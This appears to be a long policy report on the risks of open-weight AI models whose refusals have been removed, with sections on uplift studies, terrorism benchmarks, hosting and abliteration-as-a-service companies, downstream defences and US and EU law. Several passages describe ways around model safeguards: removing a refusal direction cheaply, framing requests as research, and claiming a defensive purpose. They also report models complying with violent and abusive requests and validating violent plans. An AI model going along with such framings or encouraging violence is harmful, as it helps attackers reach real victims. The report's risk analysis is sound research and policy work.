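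Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Very large benefits therefore seem unlikely for novices using the models of the time.

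Part of the reason was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

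The trial tested models with only some of their guardrails off. The volunteers used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the system-level safety classifiers disabled. Hong and colleagues don't report removing the refusals that developers had trained into the weights. Those refusals may not have mattered much because the tasks were harmless, but the result can't show what a model without them would do for someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

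Results differ for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology expertise difficult questions and programming problems, some with AI and some without. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

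AI gave volunteers no advantage in one exercise, a virus design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the volunteers didn't have to find the paper themselves. If they are right, part of AI's benefit comes from finding information. Their evidence is limited, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise and some models refused to do it.

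Guardrails were on in this study but seem to have achieved little. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but the finding suggests that removing refusals would have added little for questions like these. Refusals matter more for more openly dangerous requests. The released gpt-oss failed to score on OpenAI's questions about creating biological threats only because it refused to answer them.

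The two studies are compatible if AI helps people more with knowledge than with practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches a similar view and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Neither study covers what is probably the most important case, a malicious person with laboratory skills who lacks one piece of knowledge. Both used models from 2025, and current open-weight models are more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. The evidence in biology so far is consistent with a small increase in the chance of a very large disaster, which is difficult to weigh against everyday harms.

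### Extremist violence

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, ran the broadest test of how models respond to would-be attackers. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives results for 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded almost 2,500 responses to requests based on how terrorists might use AI. Each request was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Giving research as the reason for the same request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms.

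Two of the 27 models were copies altered to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received about the same number of requests, these two produced about 7% of the responses, so at least three quarters of the useful responses came from models with their guardrails intact. Removing refusals clearly makes a model more compliant, but many unaltered models were already fairly compliant.

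This benchmark is a better guide to marginal risk than most because it includes a comparison with web searches. But it still relies on graders' opinions about what would be useful, because nobody tried to act on the answers, and it covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation calls the results a conservative floor because real users ask follow-up questions. That is reasonable as a claim about how often models comply, but not necessarily about harm, since most people who obtain such an answer will presumably never hurt anyone.

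Tech Against Terrorism has also collected over 30 publicly known cases of people getting practical help from AI with extremist or mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though some of these people might have killed without AI. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives several examples, all involving ChatGPT. A 16-year-old in Finland used it to write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. The Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a school shooting. Supporters of extremist groups have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which suggests some of them prefer a convenient closed model to an altered one.

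Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that he expects attackers to use AI more often, but doesn't expect AI to increase the number of attacks. He also doubts that it will make attacks more successful. Would-be attackers can already find bomb-making instructions online. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agreed that a determined person will find most information eventually. He thinks AI mainly makes things faster and easier for people who would otherwise lack the time or ability.

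### Encouragement

Hadley is more worried about conversation, and told DW that a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from a manual. Emily Klein, who works on online threats at the US organisation Moonshot (not the Chinese AI company), said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can move a person towards violence faster by validating grievances. Samuel Hunter had the same concern about the cheerful replies that some altered models gave to violent plans.

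A human planner is a closer baseline here than the internet, because a web page can't respond to questions. Dass described how people in conflict zones used to contact potential attackers on social media and try to motivate them, a role that AI now partly fills for people acting alone. A human planner takes time and risks exposure with every message, whereas a model on a laptop can be used at any hour without the conversation being reported to anyone.

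Models with guardrails can encourage people too, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did. It is less clear whether altered models encourage people more than their originals do. Fafuła found that two altered models expressed less doubt, but the task was predicting share prices. Hunter's anecdotes are striking, but they don't show how often a model behaves this way or whether it has changed what anyone did.

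### Child sexual abuse material

Complying with a request for child sexual abuse material leads to harm much more directly than explaining a weapon, which harms nobody until someone builds it. A sexual image of a real child is harmful as soon as someone makes it. Written stories, which the altered Gemma 3 produced for the Financial Times and Alice, need not depict a real child, so the harm is less direct. Refusing these requests would still not obstruct any body of legitimate work.

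Guardrails have not fully prevented this misuse. WXXI News reports that people have also used popular hosted chatbots to make deepfake abuse material, though a provider that finds out can at least step in. Kapoor and colleagues warn that generated material could overwhelm the police. Investigators may also lose time looking for a child who doesn't exist instead of helping a real one.

So the marginal risk here comes mainly from volume and ease, as it does with sexual images of adults. Its size is unknown. Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI for non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is are still limited.

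### Why the record is thin

The cases that have become public vary a great deal in how well anyone can confirm them.

| Reported misuse | Model | Strength of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Open-weight image generators | Several documented incidents | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Chatbot sold to cybercriminals | Closed (Grok) | Security researchers traced it | Todd |
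| Manifesto before a school stabbing | Closed (ChatGPT) | Press report of a known attack | DW |
| Research into explosives for an attack | "Uncensored", otherwise unidentified | Anecdote: a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room | WXXI News |
| Help with scam calls | Heretic recommended | Anecdote: advice on a forum, with no known scam | WXXI News |
| Pornography | Abliterated models | Anecdote: users' own posts | WXXI News |

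No chat model with its refusals removed appears among the better-documented cases. Criminals may rarely use such models, or investigators may be less able to detect it when they do. A hosted service keeps conversations that the company can examine and a court can demand. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2025 that court filings increasingly include chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions, DW reported. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model normally doesn't see how people use it, even on rented machines. If someone runs the model at home, the police may learn how it was used only if they seize the computer and the conversations are still on it.

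Evidence from victims is also incomplete. A company may know that someone broke into its network, but it can seldom tell from the malicious code which model wrote it. Terrorist attacks are so rare that even a large increase in risk could take years to show up in the statistics.

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers can watch what volunteers do. But neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave one group an altered model and another group the same model with its refusals intact, so their results can't isolate the effect of removing the refusals.

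## Who can guard a model once it has been downloaded

Security built into the systems around a model works only if someone runs those systems. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can ban a person who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine. Once a developer publishes the weights, responsibility for security falls to sites that host altered models, companies that sell access to them, businesses that build products on them, people who protect likely targets, and governments.

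### Sites that host altered models

Hugging Face has the best chance to act before a model is downloaded. It bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an archive of the site's rules, quotes another clause requiring uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks its rules and suspend or close the uploader's account.

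It's unclear whether an abliterated model breaks these rules. The ban on hacking models depends on the maker's purpose, and an abliterated model answers questions about hacking only because it answers questions about everything. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that the edit "turns a model into an answering machine". The clause on abuse and terrorism depends on risk, so a model that refuses nothing seems to break it unless the uploader has added some other protection. Applied strictly, the clause could cover most of the 6,500 altered models on the site. But ConductAtlas labels it as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

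Hugging Face has the authority to go further, because another clause quoted by ConductAtlas lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. The archived policy is dated April 2025, before Heretic made altered models so easy to produce. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October 2026.

Hugging Face's enforcement in 2026 was hard to predict. In early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 labeled in its name as abliterated for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which people could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other uploaders also advertised models for hacking. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what people type). Hugging Face did not answer questions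 about why it had removed one model and left the others.

A single removal doesn't show what rule the company was applying. If the name was the problem, the uploader could have fixed it by renaming the same weights. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about where the line should be.

Anyone can report a model to Hugging Face. According to the site's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion, so the uploader can see the complaint. This is fair to uploaders but may discourage people from reporting someone they fear.

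GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Heretic itself, has a narrower rule. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns that are causing harm, but makes an exception for anything that had a "dual-use purpose" before the abuse. Heretic has legitimate uses, so it would probably qualify for the exception.

Takedowns also have a limited effect because other people can upload the files again. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and posted them on Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders some time before removing the models, which made them easier to copy. Users might have saved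 fewer copies if the takedown had been sudden, although popular models would probably have survived anyway.

Deleting models can still make them harder for casual users to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Three accounts had posted more than half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so Hugging Face could remove a large share of them by acting against only a few accounts.

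Hugging Face has much more control over models it runs on its own computers. Its Spaces feature lets people try models in a web browser, so the company could check every request and output. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited in mid-2026. The researchers gave nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, although Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without the subject's consent.

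AI Forensics then set up a decoy Space that collected requests without producing any images. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% were sexual, even though nothing marked the Space as meant for adult content. About 50 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, targeted a minor. These submissions can't be used to judge what all of Hugging Face's users do, but they were made on the company's own service, where the company could have filtered them.

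### Companies that sell access to altered models

Other companies run altered models as a business. In September 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration.ai launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the startup runs the model itself and sells access, and doesn't offer the weights for download.

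Abliteration.ai sets few limits of its own. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm and can't produce images or video. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the company was working on preventing violence but had not introduced robust identity checks.

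Customers can also set rules through an optional moderation layer. A business that builds an app on the altered model can use this layer to decide what its users may ask. The layer doesn't stop a customer who wants to cause harm, because that customer won't set any rules.

Abliteration.ai's co-founder, identified only as Devon, says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security companies told TechCrunch that such tools are valuable for advanced tests, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared abliterated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to cause harm.

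Weidmann can't see what people do with Heretic, but every request to Abliteration.ai passes through the company's own servers, as requests to ChatGPT pass through OpenAI's. Abliteration.ai could check who its customers are, monitor what they ask and close the accounts of those who attack people, without restoring the model's refusals. A security team would lose little by proving its identity. The company has therefore chosen to keep its checks weak, though the product it sells is also a model that "doesn't say no".

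That makes such companies an attractive target for government regulation. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends obligations that extend to inference providers, the companies that run models for other people. Customers might respond by going back to running altered models privately, but many couldn't do so with the best ones. Running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware notes. Rules for inference providers would therefore have the most effect on the largest models and very little on those that fit on a laptop.

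A customer could also rent bare machines from a cloud company and install the altered model there. The company would know who was paying but normally wouldn't inspect what the customer ran, and many businesses would object if it did. Identity checks on customers who rent very large numbers of chips would be less intrusive, but they would only show who could run a large model and wouldn't reveal what they used it for.

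### Businesses that build products on a model

A business that deploys a model can surround it with filters, limited permissions, logs and human approval. These controls can work even if the model never refuses a request, as long as the business wants them to.

Suppose a furniture shop builds a customer-service agent on an abliterated model. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and reply to customers. A filter checks messages in both directions and blocks anything harmful or unrelated to furniture. The order database returns only the logged-in customer's records. The payment system automatically pays refunds of up to €50, but an employee must approve anything larger. The shop also logs every message and action.

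A customer asks a model for a neighbour's address, claiming to be her brother. The model sends a request to the database, which runs ordinary code that checks the customer's login. The address belongs to another account, so the database returns nothing, regardless of what the customer told the model. Another customer tells the model that a manager promised him a €900 refund. The model requests the payment, but an employee checks the order and rejects it.

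Someone could still obtain 40 refunds of €49, a total of €1,960, without anyone approving a payment. An employee would notice this only by reading the log, so the shop should also limit the total that each customer can receive. An employee who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop checking them closely, especially if the agent writes a confident summary of each one. The altered models in Fafuła's experiment expressed less doubt than the originals, which would make this problem worse.

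The shop has less protection against harmful words than against harmful actions. If a customer asks how to poison someone, no database or payment limit applies, so only the filter can stop the answer. Suppose the filter misses one such request in 100. If the shop used the original model, which refuses 95% of such requests, and the two guardrails failed independently, only one in 2,000 would get an answer. In practice they would often fail together, because a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may also get past the model. Still, the shop would be better off with the original model. It has given up a second guardrail and gained nothing, since selling furniture doesn't require the information that guardrail blocks.

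A shop owner who uses the agent to trick customers into giving up their card details can change every control, because each one is a setting.

| Harm | What stops a dishonest customer | Why it doesn't stop a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing other people's records | Database permissions | The owner already has the records |
| Taking money by deception | Refund limits and employee approval | The owner sets the limits and chooses the employees |
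| Repeating a small fraud many times | Logs and a total limit | The owner can ignore or delete the logs |
| Getting harmful instructions | Input and output filters | The owner can switch the filters off |

For this reason, Casper and colleagues leave external filters out of their list of technical safeguards specific to open-weight models. Filters, permissions and logs protect an organisation and its customers from outsiders, accidents and the model's own mistakes. The fraudster has to worry instead about organisations he doesn't control, such as a bank that notices a pattern of complaints or a payment company that closes his account.

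Honest businesses also need to know which model they are running. The law firm Akerman warned in a client alert that organisations using open-weight models internally face an attack that requires little skill. That is true only in a limited sense, because an outsider would have to break into a company's server before abliterating the copy on it, and could then do worse damage. It is more likely that an employee will download an altered copy from a public site by mistake, or choose one because it refuses less, without telling whoever is responsible for security.

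In *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, calls this a supply chain problem. He says companies need to know where a model came from and who has changed it, and to monitor it while it runs. A company can do the first part easily by downloading models only from their developers and checking that the files match the official release. But that doesn't make the model's refusals dependable. Axios reported that hackers got GLM-5.2 to help them just by saying they wanted to protect their company.

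### Software patches and DNA orders

Downstream defences work even when everyone who handled the model was careless or malicious. Software patches are one such defence, but AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total was listed as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the rest may have been recent reports or fixes that nobody had recorded.

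Large companies can fix flaws faster than volunteers can. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program has no comparable staff.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed, so as the total doubles, the number they exploit roughly doubles too. The low share still suggests that defenders can concentrate on a small minority of flaws.

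In biology, the closest equivalent to a patch is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want anything dangerous. An altered model can explain how to use DNA but can't supply it, so screening still works even if all the model's guardrails have been removed.

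Screening of DNA orders is broad but incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders, and the group estimates that they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Its rules are voluntary, and customers can look for a supplier outside the group. Benchtop machines that make DNA could also reduce the share these companies make. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it didn't bind privately funded buyers. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025.

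Defenders can improve screening after they discover a weakness, but a developer can't change weights that other people already hold. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that their sequences looked different but might still work. Some screening software missed many of the new versions. After the software's makers updated it, the tools caught on average 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous.

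### American law

In late April 2026 NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily people could get such software on "kind of the black market", WXXI News reported. But people mostly get altered models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, well-known companies that distribute them openly. The files are legal, so lawmakers can't rely on police to shut down their distribution as they could with a black market.

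In September, Gizmodo reported that federal policy still did not require developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a framework under which the largest AI developers would voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check, but the framework exempted all open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was alarmed that American companies such as Abliteration.ai could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

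State laws on advanced AI, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, focus on the companies that train the largest models. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it requires the largest of them to publish safety plans. Someone who downloads a model and edits its weights hasn't done that training, so the law places no duties on that person.

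Ordinary criminal law applies whatever software a person uses. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, and so is making sexual images of a real child. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and it requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But the act doesn't cover the models themselves, so a woman can get a fake picture of herself taken down while the model that produced it stays online, where people can use it to make more.

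These laws also depend on finding the culprit, often after the harm is done. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* described an intensifying debate in Washington over open-weight models after the break-in at Hugging Face. A new ban on releasing open weights would also come too late for copies already on private machines, which will keep working whatever Congress decides.

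### European law

The EU's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting how it works and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks. According to Özcan and colleagues, a developer can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law encourages it to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model.

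A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most powerful models and a third of 10²³ for others.

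Abliteration takes far less computation than the lowest of these thresholds. A model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it processes, so one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion calculations per token. Reaching a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²², would take about 240 billion tokens. Estimating a refusal direction takes a few hundred short requests, or tens of thousands of tokens in total. Even a tool that tests hundreds of different edits would typically need only millions of tokens.

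Most hostile retraining also falls below the one-third threshold. The biology retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models, so someone could repeat it hundreds of times and still be under the threshold.

The Commission's test measures how much work a modifier did, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. Removing refusals arguably changes a model's systemic risk. The Commission called its threshold indicative, so it could in principle decide that a particular edit makes someone a provider. But a person who abliterates a model can reasonably read the guidelines as exempting them from the provider's duties.

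The threshold is high for a good reason. Thousands of small businesses retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and retraining even on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. If weakening a guardrail were enough to make someone a provider, a dentist's office that had retrained a model on its appointment notes might take on duties meant for AI companies. A narrower rule could cover only people who deliberately remove guardrails and then distribute the model or sell access to it. Regulators would find sellers easier to identify than anonymous uploaders, and the rule would fit a company like Abliteration.ai, which advertises that it has removed guardrails.

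Other parts of EU law regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. Engadget reported that the EU was moving towards a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, which would apply whatever model an app was built on. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't extend to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. Someone who runs an altered model at home for fun therefore has no duties under the Act, though they can still commit a crime with it.
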